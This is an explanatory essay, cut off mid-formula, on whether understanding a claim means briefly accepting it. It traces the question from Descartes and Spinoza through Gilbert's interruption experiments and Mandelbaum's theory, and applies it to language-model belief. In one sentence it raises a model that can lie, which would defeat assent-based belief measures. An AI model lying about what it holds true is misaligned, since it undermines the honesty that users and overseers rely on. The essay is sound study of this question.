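# Does understanding a claim require provisionally accepting it? Evidence from people and language models

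## What it would mean to understand a claim without accepting it

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a person can understand a claim without at least briefly taking it to be true. Since about 1990, psychologists have also tried to answer this by experiment. Researchers can now also study the question in language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text. A reader who knows a little geography understands the false sentence "Lake Geneva is a saltwater lake" and rejects it in perhaps a second. The reader may have considered the idea without judging it and then rejected it after checking it against memory, or may have very briefly believed that the lake was salty before rejecting the idea.

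Most philosophers have assumed that people can consider a thought without accepting or rejecting it. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who thinks this assumption is false, traces it back at least to the Stoics. The assumption matches how reading feels, but introspection is a poor guide to what happens in the mind within a second.

Four states need separate names here:

- Representation is encoding what a claim says, well enough to recall it, paraphrase it or reason about it, whether or not one takes it to be true.
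- Acceptance is treating a claim as true, even if only for a moment and open to later rejection.
- Settled belief is the lasting attitude that remains once the matter is closed.
- Endorsement is the measurable form of acceptance in a language model. The model answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true, in its own voice and without attributing it to a source.

Settled belief is close to what philosophers usually mean by "belief". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it is roughly the attitude of regarding something as true, and it needs no active thought: a man who finds plaid ties hideous goes on believing so while he thinks about something else. Acceptance, by contrast, may be over in half a second and leave nothing behind. (Philosophers also have their own use of "acceptance", for a voluntary decision to stop inquiring and proceed as if the matter were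 settled. A scientist can accept a theory in that sense without thinking it literally true. The acceptance at issue here need not involve any decision.)

In ordinary language, people often seem to represent a claim without accepting it. When someone says, "Suppose Lake Geneva were a saltwater lake; which fish could live in it?", the listener works out that herring might and perch would not. Readers of a novel in which the lake is salty expect the characters to go thirsty in their boat, but would still expect fresh water on a trip to Geneva. If a friend reports, "The guide told us that Lake Geneva is a saltwater lake," the listener can believe that the guide said so without believing that the lake is salty. Denial is the oddest case, since a reader has to represent a salty lake to know what "Lake Geneva is not a saltwater lake" rules out.

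These cases show that people often end up representing a claim without a settled belief in it, which nobody disputes. They don't settle whether acceptance comes first, because a philosopher who thinks it does can reply that the novel's readers accept each sentence and then keep it separate from their other beliefs. But the cases do help to show what acceptance would look like if that separation failed. A reader of the novel might tell a friend, some months later, that the lake is salty.

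### Descartes, Spinoza and the library

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes had to explain why people make mistakes if, as he had argued, a perfect God made the human mind and would not deceive it. He divided judgment between two faculties. The understanding only apprehends ideas, which involves no error, and the will affirms or denies them. People make mistakes because the will ranges more widely than the understanding, so they affirm things they do not clearly perceive. They could avoid this by withholding judgment. On his account, then, there is always a stage at which a person has the idea of a salty lake in mind but has neither affirmed nor denied it.

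Lin points out in *Affirmation, Judgment, and Epistemic Theodicy in Descartes and Spinoza* that Descartes's view lets attitude vary independently of content: a person can affirm an idea, deny that same idea or do neither. Lin also gives the standard objection that belief does not seem to be up to us. No sum of money could get a person to believe that the moon is made of blue cheese. This is a good objection to the claim that we judge freely, but understanding could still come before judgment in an involuntary process. Psychologists keep only that order in what they call the Cartesian model, on which people first understand a claim neutrally and then use a single process to judge it true or false.

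In *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza denied that understanding an idea and accepting it are two separate steps. He held that to have an idea is already to affirm something, and rejected the view that ideas are "mute pictures on a panel" that the will must then approve. His stated argument is that nobody can affirm that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles without having the idea of a triangle, and that nobody can have the idea of a triangle without affirming this of it. He concludes that the affirmation is nothing beyond the idea. Since he claims to have picked the example at random, the same should hold for every affirmation.

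The triangle argument is not strong, because the triangle is a special case. The sum of its angles follows from what a triangle is. Lin's counterexample is that a person could have the idea of Paris without affirming that it is the capital of France. Similarly, a person could have the idea of Lake Geneva or salt without affirming a particular fact about it.

Spinoza does better with an obvious objection, that people can imagine a winged horse without believing in one. He asks, "what is perceiving a winged horse other than affirming wings of the horse?" A child who imagines the horse, and has no other idea that rules it out, will believe it is there. Adults differ from the child only in having other ideas that exclude the horse. For example, they may know that horse bones are too heavy for feathers to lift, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy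 of Mind* suggests. For Spinoza, even suspending judgment is perceiving that one's idea is inadequate, rather than freely choosing to hold back. Negation on this account always comes after affirmation and depends on it. It remains unclear why one of two contradictory ideas should prevail, since each excludes the other equally. Commentators mostly answer that the idea with more causal power in the mind prevails.

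*Judgment and belief, in early modern philosophy* (Marušić, 2017) describes Hume as insisting, against Spinoza, that people conceive some ideas without believing them.

Psychologists use Spinoza's name for the view that people accept every claim as they understand it, and that only rejection takes a further step. This Spinozan model differs somewhat from Spinoza's own doctrine, which does not specify when acceptance and rejection happen. An adult who already has an idea that excludes the horse's existence may never take the horse to be real, even for a moment. Lin also argues that Spinoza's "affirmation" is a technical notion unconnected to belief in the ordinary sense. On this reading, every idea purports to show the world as it is, even the idea of a sun two hundred feet away in someone who knows the true distance. If Lin is right, experiments on readers can test the order of events in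 the psychologists' model, but they cannot confirm or refute Spinoza's doctrine.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who revived the dispute, explained the two orders with the example of a large library that holds mostly non-fiction. The staff want visitors to be able to tell the fiction from the rest. They could put blue tags on non-fiction and red tags on fiction, or they could tag only the fiction and let visitors take any untagged book as non-fiction, which would require far fewer tags. In the mind, a veracity tag is a mark that memory keeps with a claim to show whether it is true or false. A Cartesian mind tags both true and false claims, while a Spinozan mind tags only the false ones.

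Once the staff have finished tagging, the two libraries work equally well, and a visitor to either can tell that a novel is fiction. But if the staff have to stop halfway through a delivery, an untagged novel looks exactly like nonfiction in the library that tags only fiction, while in the library that tags every book, the missing tag shows that nobody has processed the novel yet.

| Claim | Model | Processing finishes | Processing stops early |
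|---|---|---|---|
| True | Cartesian | judged true | undecided |
| True | Spinozan | judged true | judged true |
| False | Cartesian | judged false | undecided |
| False | Spinozan | judged false | judged true |

Asking people about the Lake Geneva claim after they have had time to consider it will therefore never separate the models, so Gilbert's experiments interrupted people. If the Spinozan model is right, interruption should make people judge false claims true, but should not change their judgments of true claims. The table assumes, however, that readers who find no tag will say so. A Cartesian reader who guessed "true" whenever they found no tag would give the same answers as a Spinozan one.

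### How a language model meets a claim

A large language model, in the strict sense that Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives the term, is a function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next:

$$P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

A chatbot is a program that runs this function repeatedly. Each time, it draws a token from the resulting probabilities and adds it to the text, until the reply is complete.

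A language model calculates its output probabilities from the input tokens using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of processing stages, called layers. At each layer, the weights determine how a token's list changes based on the lists for the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They depend on the text being processed, whereas the weights stay fixed once the model is trained.

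A false claim can enter a model in two ways. The first is through the prompt, the text the model receives as input, as when a user pastes an article containing the Lake Geneva sentence into a chat. The sentence changes the model's activations, and through them the probabilities of what comes next, but not its weights. A new conversation has no trace of it unless the surrounding software copies the text in again. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* that correcting a model by adding information to its input has no effect on other inputs where the correction would be just as relevant.

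The other way in is training. Here the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that the actual next token becomes a little more probable. In symbols, training reduces

$$-\sum_n \log P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

over the training text. If that text includes the sentence about Lake Geneva, the weights move so as to make "saltwater" likelier after "Lake Geneva is a", and the change carries over to every later conversation.

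That formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence changes the weights by the same rule as a true one. But the objective does not require a model to endorse whatever it trains on, because the probabilities are conditional on the preceding text, which may be "In the novel," or "It is a myth that". A model could satisfy the objective by learning to continue with "saltwater" after those words and with "freshwater" elsewhere. The objective also permits a model that produces the claim in other contexts, so experiments are needed to show which of the two training tends to produce.

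People form a memory of a sentence as they read it, but in a model reading and forming memories are separate processes, so we have to ask about acceptance in each. It's also less clear what it would mean for a model to accept a claim "at first". That could mean accepting it in the early layers rather than the late ones, or accepting it before reaching the words that retract it.

### What "belief" can mean for a model

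Many philosophers are functionalists about belief. They hold that a state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes, whatever it consists of. Someone who believes that the lake is salty will tend to infer that its water is bad for tomatoes, bring a bottle of water on the boat, and say "salty" when asked. This account doesn't restrict belief to brains. Hase and colleagues take the same view of models, following an argument the philosopher Daniel Dennett makes about raccoons. Dennett argues that we may call the animal's inner state a "registration" or a "data-structure", but we still predict its behaviour with the same reasoning we use for beliefs.

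They also turned the idea into tests. An edit that changes a model's answer on whether a viper is a vertebrate should also change its answer on whether a viper has a brain, but not its answer on whether Chile is a country. The small models of 2021 did poorly on tests like these, giving consistent answers to paraphrases of a question less than 70 percent of the time.

Current models are far more coherent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all of a model's answers on a case with one hidden number $z$ between 0 and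 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ they assumed

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants fitted to that decision. The equation is restrictive on purpose, because a flexible enough formula could squeeze any behaviour at all into a single number. Estimating $z$ from one group of answers, they predicted the rest. For highly capable models the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models scored much lower.

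This is good evidence that the concept of "belief" in the functional sense is useful for prediction. But it concerns uncertain yes-or-no questions and leaves open whether reading a claim is enough to produce the belief. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then questioned several separate continuations, and found that its degrees of belief had shifted during the reasoning. They conclude that it sometimes makes sense to credit a belief to one instance, meaning the model together with the text in its context, rather than to the underlying model. A claim in a prompt could give a belief only to an instance, whereas a claim in the training text could give one to every instance of the model.

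Shanahan urges caution about applying the word "belief" to language models. The bare function from tokens to probabilities is passive. It encodes knowledge in some sense, but talk of its beliefs is misleading because we normally apply the word to creatures that act and find things out. Even a fluent chatbot cannot go and check whether a pot is full of water. Less caution is needed as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run code, and perhaps a body. Shanahan explicitly offers this as advice about how to use a word, not as a metaphysical verdict that models "just" predict tokens. This advice is also a weak objection to experiments on the systems people actually use, since many of them already look things up and run code.

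Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise a more fundamental objection in *Are Language Models Rational?*. They grant that a model's internal states represent the world, but deny that this is enough to make any of them beliefs. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining, so the two differ even when they represent the same thing. For a model trained only to predict the next token, the only standard is whether its internal states help predict the text. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, that picture would not be a mistake by this standard. They conclude that such a model has representations but no beliefs.

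Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this to every model. On their view, internal states can get the function of being true from later training in which human raters reward truthful answers, from a camera, or from training text that developers have selected for its truth. They admit that the first of these has a weakness, because raters can only reward what they themselves think is true.

How far to accept this account depends on whether a state's history and purpose help determine what kind of state it is, which functionalists can deny. If two models answered every question about Lake Geneva identically but only one had been trained for truthfulness, then on this account perhaps only that one would have a belief about the lake. The account also has an awkward consequence for the dispute about understanding. If a purely pre-trained model by nature has no beliefs, then it represents every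 claim without believing any, which settles the question for such models before anyone runs an experiment.

The functional sense is worth adopting because it leaves something to find out. It need not involve strong claims about models' minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version, in which ascribing mental states to models does not imply that those states are equivalent to human ones, just as ascribing them to animals does not. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) gives similarly modest definitions. Endorsement is an output that presents a proposition as true, and suspension of judgment is an output that explicitly withholds endorsement from both the proposition and its negation. By this definition, a model that disclaims certainty but keeps affirming the claim has not suspended judgment.

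Endorsement, as used here, includes reasoning and action as well as statements. Suppose someone asks a model that has read the false sentence whether water from Lake Geneva is safe for tomatoes. The model endorses the claim if it warns about the salt, but only represents the claim if it replies that the article calls the lake salty when the lake is fresh.

A simple yes is weaker evidence than it looks. Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure a model's strength of belief in a proposition $p$ by asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and comparing the total probability of all the ways of assenting, $as(p)$, with that of all the ways of dissenting, $ds(p)$:

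$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

The ratio excludes evasive replies, which is sensible. But as they point out, it fails for a model that can lie. A model playing a character poses much the same problem. Conversely, a model might accept a claim internally for a few layers without showing it in its output, which is why some researchers train truth probes to read a model's activations directly.

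### Whether acceptance must come with understanding, and whether it tends to

"Does understanding a claim require accepting it?" can be a question about whether acceptance has to happen or whether it usually does, and different evidence is relevant to each.

Spinoza holds that understanding a claim necessarily involves accepting it. If an idea is itself an affirmation, nobody can understand the sentence about Lake Geneva without affirming it. Experiments in which people accept false claims cannot establish this view, however many there are, but one clear case of a reader who fully represents the claim without ever accepting it would refute it. Such a case is hard to find because a defender can always reply that the acceptance ended before anyone could measure it, and a version of the view that sets no minimum duration for acceptance cannot be tested.

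The question about tendency is easier to work with. People might be able to hold a claim neutrally and still slide into accepting it whenever they are tired or busy, so we can study how often this happens, under what conditions, and how long the effect lasts. For language models, tendency matters more than necessity because engineers can change how the next model works. The tendency may also depend on whether a model reads a claim in its prompt or is trained on it. The same model could discuss the article about Lake Geneva at length without endorsing it, but tell a user not to drink the water after being trained on enough documents that repeat the sentence.

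## The view that understanding includes acceptance

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) use perception to make the Spinozan model look less strange. When people see something, they argue, acceptance plainly comes before checking. A driver who sees a dachshund lying in the road swerves at once, without first considering neutrally whether it is there, and motorists on a desert highway see oil on the road and only afterwards realise that it is a mirage. If the way the mind handles sentences grew out of the way it handles what it sees, people might also accept a shout of "There's a charging rhinoceros!" before checking whether it is true.

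The analogy with vision gives more reason to test the model than to believe it, because what people see is usually accurate, whereas they are sometimes told lies. Gilbert and colleagues found another hint in research on reading, which showed that people confirm true affirmative sentences faster than they reject false ones. The psychologists Clark and Chase explained this by supposing that readers start with a sentence's "truth index" set to true and change it only if the sentence doesn't match the facts. This accounts for the difference in speed, but starting with the index set to true need not mean accepting the sentence.

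### Three experiments from 1990

Gilbert and colleagues told 35 female students that they would learn Hopi words by guessing their meanings and sometimes finding out later whether they had guessed correctly. A screen showed 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each. The "Hopi" words were nonsense, so the students could not judge the sentences from prior knowledge. Two or ten seconds after each sentence, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. This interrupted her after she had had ample time to understand the sentence but almost no time to process the word "true" or "false".

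At the end, the students answered questions based on the sentences, such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" They could answer "true", "false", "never seen", or, if they remembered the sentence but had learned nothing about its truth, "no information". The table gives the answers as percentages. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| Sentence | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Neither |
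|---|---|---|---|
| True, undisturbed | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| True, interrupted | 58 | 17 | 25 |
| False, undisturbed | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| False, interrupted | 33 | 35 | 32 |

Interruption reduced correct answers for false sentences from 55 to 35 percent but barely changed them for true sentences (55 and 58 percent). The Cartesian model predicts that interruption should reduce correct answers for both.

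The result is less clear-cut than that comparison suggests. Correct answers to false sentences fell by 20 points, of which 12 went to "true" and 8 to answers that were neither "true" nor "false". All 20 should have gone to "true" if the mind were purely Spinozan, or to "no information" if it were purely Cartesian.

The experiment was also small. Gilbert and colleagues dropped two students who had missed a tone, which left 33. Each saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the bottom row of the table is based on 66 answers, and the 12-point rise in "true" answers amounts to about eight answers. Psychologists usually want a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a result at least this large would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect. Interruption affected correct answers to true and false sentences differently, with a p-value of 0.028. The rise in false sentences called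 true, the specifically Spinozan mistake, had a p-value of 0.067, just above the threshold.

Gilbert and colleagues saw that a guessing bias, a tendency to give one answer, such as "true", when people can't remember, could produce the same pattern. They offered two pieces of evidence against this explanation. First, the test included nine questions about sentences that the students had never seen, and the students called 8 percent of these false and only 3 percent true, so they leaned towards "false" when they had nothing to remember. Second, interruption did not make the students more likely to say that they had never seen a sentence that they had seen (9 percent against 8).

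The remaining possibility is that students remembered the sentence but were unsure whether it was true or false. Gilbert and colleagues reasoned that unsure students would have hesitated, and these students did not. When they wrongly called a false sentence true, they took an average of 3.4 seconds for interrupted sentences and 4.0 seconds for uninterrupted ones.

Neither reply is decisive. A pairing may seem wrong to a student because she has never seen it before, whereas "twyrin" and "doctor" seem familiar. Her answers about unseen sentences are therefore a poor guide to how she guesses about the ones she has seen. People can also guess quickly.

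The undisturbed rows of the table me​an​while give stronger evidence against guessing.

 

Students must often have forgotten the verdict on those sentences too. If they tended to answer "true" when they forgot, they should have called more false sentences true than true sentences false, but the rates were nearly equal, at 21 and 22 percent. The same figures, however, are hard to explain if the mind tags only false claims. Ordinary forgetting should then also lead students to call false sentences true, and nothing should lead them to call true sentences false.

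Even if the effect is real, it might only be a habit. Most of what people hear is true, so they may assume truth unless they have reason not to. If so, they should be able to drop the assumption when they expect lies. Gilbert and colleagues wrote that if people can do this, "this piece of the Spinozan position is plainly wrong".

Their next experiment tested this with faces. Twenty women watched a video of 16 smiling men. The cover story was that experimenters had put half the men in a happy mood and half in a sad one before asking them all to smile. The word "true" or "false", shown sometimes before the face and sometimes after it, indicated whether each man's happiness was real. On four trials a tone then sounded, and the women had to report whether it was high or low. Afterwards they saw eight of the faces again and judged each man's happiness true or false.

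Among the 18 women whose data Gilbert and colleagues kept, interruption again had little effect on accuracy for true items (60 percent correct uninterrupted, 65 percent interrupted) but lowered it for false ones (from 65 to 35 percent). The women therefore called about 65 percent of the interrupted faces sincere, whichever verdict they had seen. They might have treated every face as sincere by default, or they might have lost the verdict and tended to answer "true". A test with only two answers cannot distinguish these explanations. The smiles themselves probably did not cause this tendency, since two judges rated their sincerity at an average of 4.9 on a nine-point scale.

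Whether the warning came before or after the face made no detectable difference. This is important to the theory because a viewer who already knows that a smile is false could take it as false from the start. However, each woman saw only one interrupted false face with the warning first, so there were just eighteen answers, and a real benefit of being forewarned could easily have gone undetected.

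The last experiment had no interruptions. Thirty students, one of whom was excluded, learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, such as that it has white fur. They then saw sentences about glarks, some of them false ("Glarks have brown fur"). Before each sentence, the computer told them either to judge whether it was true or just to read it as fast as possible. A dummy eye-tracker discouraged them from skipping the reading. Some of the sentences they had only read appeared again about ten seconds later, and this time the students had to judge whether they were true.

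Speed-reading a false sentence lowered the accuracy of students' later judgements of it from 83.1 to 75.5 percent, while speed-reading a true one raised accuracy from 91.6 to 95.9 percent. Judging a sentence the first time made students more accurate the second time, so reading a false sentence reduced accuracy only when they did not have to assess it. Response times suggest that students told to speed-read were not also assessing the sentences, because they spent 1.3 seconds on true and false sentences alike. When they had to judge, they took 1.9 seconds, and longer for false sentences than for true ones.

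This is the most direct of the three tests, because the students only had to understand the sentences. It also found the smallest effect. Each student judged five false sentences after speed-reading them, so the drop amounts to about 11 extra errors in some 145 judgements, and the students still rejected three-quarters of the falsehoods. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the reader ends up with two conflicting records of the sentence and only sometimes relies on the wrong one. Familiarity could also explain the result, since repeated statements come to seem truer (the illusory truth effect).

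### False details in a crime report

Pressing "true" on a memory test is a weak form of acceptance. In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone asked whether people would also act on statements they knew to be false. In two of their three experiments, the statements were about a criminal defendant, and some participants read them under cognitive load, meaning that a second task took up some of their attention.

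Mandelbaum's *Thinking is Believing* (2013) describes the procedure, in which participants watched reports of two unrelated crimes crawl across a screen. They knew that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. The red statements made the crime sound worse for some participants and excused it for others. A line of digits crawled along underneath, and half the participants had to press a button whenever a 5 went by. Everyone then recommended a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

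The undistracted readers mostly set the false details aside. *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) reports that they recommended 7.03 years in prison when the false details made the crime worse and 6.03 when they excused it, a difference that was not significant. Readers distracted by watching for 5s recommended about 11 years and 5.83 years, respectively. The false details also shifted the distracted readers' opinions of how dangerous and likeable the criminal was, and of how much counselling would help him.

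In the third experiment, the false information was about a college student, and the researchers used time pressure instead of digits. Participants judged how much they liked the student. Time pressure, like load, led them to believe the false information.

These results show people using the false details as premises, which the experiment with Hopi words could not show. Nobody told the participants that the criminal deserved longer in prison, so they had to infer it from those details. On a functionalist account, using a claim as a premise is much of what it means to believe it.

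It is unclear when the load interfered. It was there throughout the reading, so a participant busy looking for a 5 may have missed that a line was red, or noticed the colour without connecting it with the content. She would then have taken the line for an ordinary statement in a crime report and had good reason to believe it. This explanation is compatible with the Cartesian model. The experiment shows how easily people fail to connect a "false" label with its claim when they are busy, and this matters in practice whichever model is right.

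### Acceptance as a reflex

Mandelbaum builds a much stronger theory on this evidence. He holds that people believe any thought that could be true or false as soon as it becomes active in their minds, whether it came from a book, a liar or their own imagination. He presents this as a fact about how the mind works, so in his view caution cannot prevent the initial belief. He thinks belief starts out as unreasonably as the anger someone may feel at a rock after stubbing a toe on it, even while knowing the rock is not to blame.

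Mandelbaum also holds that background beliefs play no part in this reflex. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, had assumed that the mind compares sensory information with memory and settles on the best hypothesis. On Mandelbaum's account, a reader who has long known that Lake Geneva is fresh still comes to believe it is salty when she reads that it is, and that knowledge can only help her get rid of the new belief.

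His best evidence for this blindness comes from research on false feedback. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard had people read 25 pairs of suicide notes and pick the real note in each pair. They told some participants that they had done well (24 right, say) and others that they had done badly (7 right). Then they revealed that the scores were fictitious and fixed in advance. Participants given high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and those given low scores still thought they were worse.

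Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff repeated the study but told people at the start that the scores were false, and the scores still swayed them. The original result alone might only show that beliefs are hard to dislodge once formed, but in this version people formed the belief despite having no reason to.

Mandelbaum uses this result against the idea that people just follow a rule of thumb such as "believe what you hear". People can usually drop a rule of thumb when they are told that it does not apply, and these participants had been told. (Gilbert's own papers leave open whether acceptance is a rule of thumb or built in.) The argument is fair, and the result is better evidence that warnings don't work than the 18 faces are. But participants rated their ability at the end of the task, after a long run of feedback. Someone could neither accept nor reject each piece of feedback at first and still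 end up with an inflated opinion of their ability. The study therefore shows that a warning is poor protection, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens in the first half-second.

The theory could also explain the well-known finding that people tend to say yes when asked whether they are happy with their social life, and also when asked whether they are unhappy with it. Psychologists already knew that people look for evidence in favour of what they believe. If considering a possibility is enough to make people believe it, they would look for evidence in favour of whichever possibility the question raises, and so tend to answer yes.

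Mandelbaum treats anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, in a similar way. People who first decide whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9 then guess, on average, that he died at 50, while those given 140 guess 67. On Mandelbaum's account, they briefly believed that he died at 9 or at 140. Those beliefs seem implausible, and a number may bring similar numbers to mind without anyone believing it. Mandelbaum answers that if the anchor only brought similar numbers to mind, people would move gradually along the number line from it, whereas experiments suggest that they move in jumps.

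An obvious objection is that a reader can think about the sentence "Dogs are made out of paper" and be quite sure that she does not believe it. Mandelbaum replies that people cannot observe their beliefs directly. They infer them from their conscious judgements, which they can access, and from their own behaviour. On his account, the reader ends up with two contradictory beliefs, a weak one that dogs are made of paper and a far stronger one that they are not. She reports only the stronger belief because only that one matches her judgement.

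Mandelbaum uses the example of Fred to make contradictory beliefs seem less odd. Fred is a thin man who sees a slight bulge whenever he looks down at his stomach. His friends assure him that he has no beer gut, and he sincerely agrees. Yet he turns sideways at mirrors, buys baggy shirts and hesitates before eating fried chicken. Mandelbaum says Fred believes both that he has a beer gut and that he does not.

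Fred does seem to believe both things. But he sees apparent evidence of a beer gut every day, which is different from considering an idea once and dismissing it. The example shows that people can sincerely deny something they believe, but not that thinking of a paper dog is enough to make someone believe in one.

This also differs from the claim made by Gilbert and colleagues, who said only that people must accept an idea "for an instant". In Mandelbaum's account, a rejected belief can persist in weakened form beneath a stronger one. He treats belief as a matter of degree and proposes that considering an idea raises belief in it to about the level at which it would generally affect behaviour. He leaves that level to be determined experimentally.

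If he is right, nobody considers a question impartially. People start out believing whatever comes to mind, then look for evidence in its favour, and at best can partly correct the resulting bias.

### Where scepticism fits in

People are not always that gullible. For example, few send money to strangers who promise riches for two hours' work a week. In *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, Porot and Mandelbaum propose that different mechanisms make the same mind credulous in one situation and shrewd in another.

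In Porot and Mandelbaum's account, acceptance needs no mechanism and takes no effort, because any thought is accepted unless something changes that. Rejection is a process that checks a claim for plausibility, the reliability of its source and consistency with what the person already believes. It needs attention, fails under cognitive load and is optional, so people often skip it. Porot and Mandelbaum suspect that it happens "concerningly" seldom.

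A separate set of processes then adjusts existing beliefs. For most subjects the adjustment is sensible. Someone who thinks the Amazon is the longest river will readily change her mind on seeing evidence for the Nile. But when evidence threatens a belief that is central to her sense of who she is, what they call a "psychological immune system" protects the belief instead. Separating these processes from acceptance helps their case, because evidence that people reason well about rivers is then not evidence against the view that understanding a claim includes accepting it.

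Porot and Mandelbaum also offer an evolutionary explanation. Many animals have beliefs about food, mates and rivals without anything like human language, so belief must be older than conversation. Early minds could safely take perception at face value. Lies became a serious problem only with richer communication, and rejection evolved to deal with them, on top of the existing acceptance system. This is Porot and Mandelbaum's main answer to Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and others who argue that humans evolved to be vigilant about what they hear. They agree that people are vigilant but deny that vigilance comes first.

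Porot and Mandelbaum cite evidence that "true" and "false" labels correct misinformation better when they come after a headline than when they come with it. They explain that a startling headline uses up attention, so a label shown at the same time may not be retained. Advance warnings have a drawback too, since the reader has to keep them in mind while taking in the news. The finding fits the Spinozan theory but is a weak test of it, because if early warnings had worked best, a Spinozan could have said that they prepared the rejection system.

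They object that the critics' argument about guessing compares Gilbert's results with experiments that put nobody under cognitive load, although load is what is supposed to block rejection. They also cite work by Asp, then under review, in which people's skin conductance differed between misremembering a false sentence as true and misremembering a true one as false. This kind of evidence is promising because it does not depend on which button people press, but researchers would need to show that the difference comes from acceptance and not, for example, from how confident people felt.

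Porot and Mandelbaum concede that people in a sceptical frame of mind "seem to be able to flexibly reject information quickly". They expect this mostly when people feel under attack, as a religious believer might at a dinner party with Richard Dawkins. The concession is sensible, but it makes the theory somewhat harder to refute. In 1990 the test was whether people who expect lies could avoid taking falsehoods as true. Now the theory's defenders can say that the acceptance was too brief to measure if people succeed, and that rejection took too much effort if they fail.

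The weak beliefs raise a similar problem. Mandelbaum allows that the belief in paper dogs will probably never affect what anyone does, which makes it hard to distinguish from no belief at all. He does suggest a test. A person who has just considered the idea that all dogs carry deadly viruses, even if they dismissed the idea, should sweat slightly on meeting a dog. But sweating alone wouldn't establish belief, since vividly imagining a deadly dog might also cause it.

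The theory still rules out some results. For example, people who expect mostly lies could be interrupted just as they learn that a statement is true. If expecting lies can change the starting point, they should mistake true statements for false ones, the reverse of what happened with the Hopi words. Gilbert and colleagues said that the Spinozan model rules this out. A quick rejection system would not easily explain it either, because interruption is supposed to stop rejection. A larger version of the experiment with faces could look for this result.

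Mandelbaum cites research on patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who seem to have trouble rejecting claims but not accepting them. If understanding a claim automatically brings acceptance, there should be no patients with the opposite condition, who understand what they read but cannot come to believe any of it. Such a patient would be very hard to reconcile with the theory, and Mandelbaum predicts that nobody will find one.

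## The view that understanding is neutral until a claim is judged

Defenders of the Cartesian model can accept that busy people mistake false claims for true ones, but they attribute the mistake to guessing. Someone who remembers a claim but has forgotten whether it was true still has to answer, and "true" is the better guess in most situations.

Like the Cartesian model, two other views include no fixed presumption of truth. The first, the expectation-violation model, holds that people tag a claim only when its truth or falsity goes against their expectations. A reader would tag only the false stories in a newspaper she trusts, and only the true claims in advertisements she distrusts. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) tested this model against the Spinozan and Cartesian models. The second view is that readers compare a claim with what they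 already know while they are still reading it. A reader who knows that Lake Geneva is fresh would then reject the sentence about salt water almost at once, however busy she was.

### What a correct answer measures

Gilbert and colleagues counted correct answers, but people can answer correctly without remembering the verdict. A student who says that "A twyrin is a doctor" was false may remember both the sentence and the verdict. She may instead remember only the sentence and guess the verdict. Or she may have forgotten both, and guessed first that she had seen the sentence and then that it was false. If interruption makes her forget verdicts, her score will depend partly on how she guesses.

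Nadarevic and Bell separate these possibilities with a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats each answer as the result of a series of steps and gives each step a probability. In experiments of this kind, people study some claims with the verdict "true", some with the verdict "false" and some with no verdict. Later they see the same claims mixed with new ones. They say which claims are old and which verdict, if any, each old one had. The model has these parameters:

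- $D$ is the probability that a person recognises an old claim.
- $d$ is the probability that she remembers the verdict on a claim she recognises. This is memory for the veracity tag.
- $b$ is the probability that she guesses "old" about a claim she does not recognise.
- $a_{fb}$ is the probability that, if she recognises a claim but has forgotten the verdict, she guesses that it had one. (The letters stand for "feedback".)
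- $a_{true}$ is the probability that she then guesses "true" and not "false".
- $g_{fb}$ and $g_{true}$ are the same two probabilities for a claim that she only guessed was old.

$D$ and $d$ can differ between true and false claims, but the guessing parameters must be the same for both, because someone who has forgotten the verdict does not know which kind of claim she is guessing about.

Suppose the claim was false. A person can reach the wrong answer "true" by recognising the claim ($D$), having forgotten the verdict ($1-d$), guessing that there was one ($a_{fb}$) and guessing that it was "true" ($a_{true}$). She can also fail to recognise the claim ($1-D$), guess that it is old ($b$), guess that it had a verdict ($g_{fb}$) and guess "true" ($g_{true}$). Multiplying along each route and adding the two gives

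$$P(\text{"true"} \mid \text{false item}) = D(1-d)\,a_{fb}\,a_{true} + (1-D)\,b\,g_{fb}\,g_{true}$$

If the claim was true, she can also get there by remembering the verdict:

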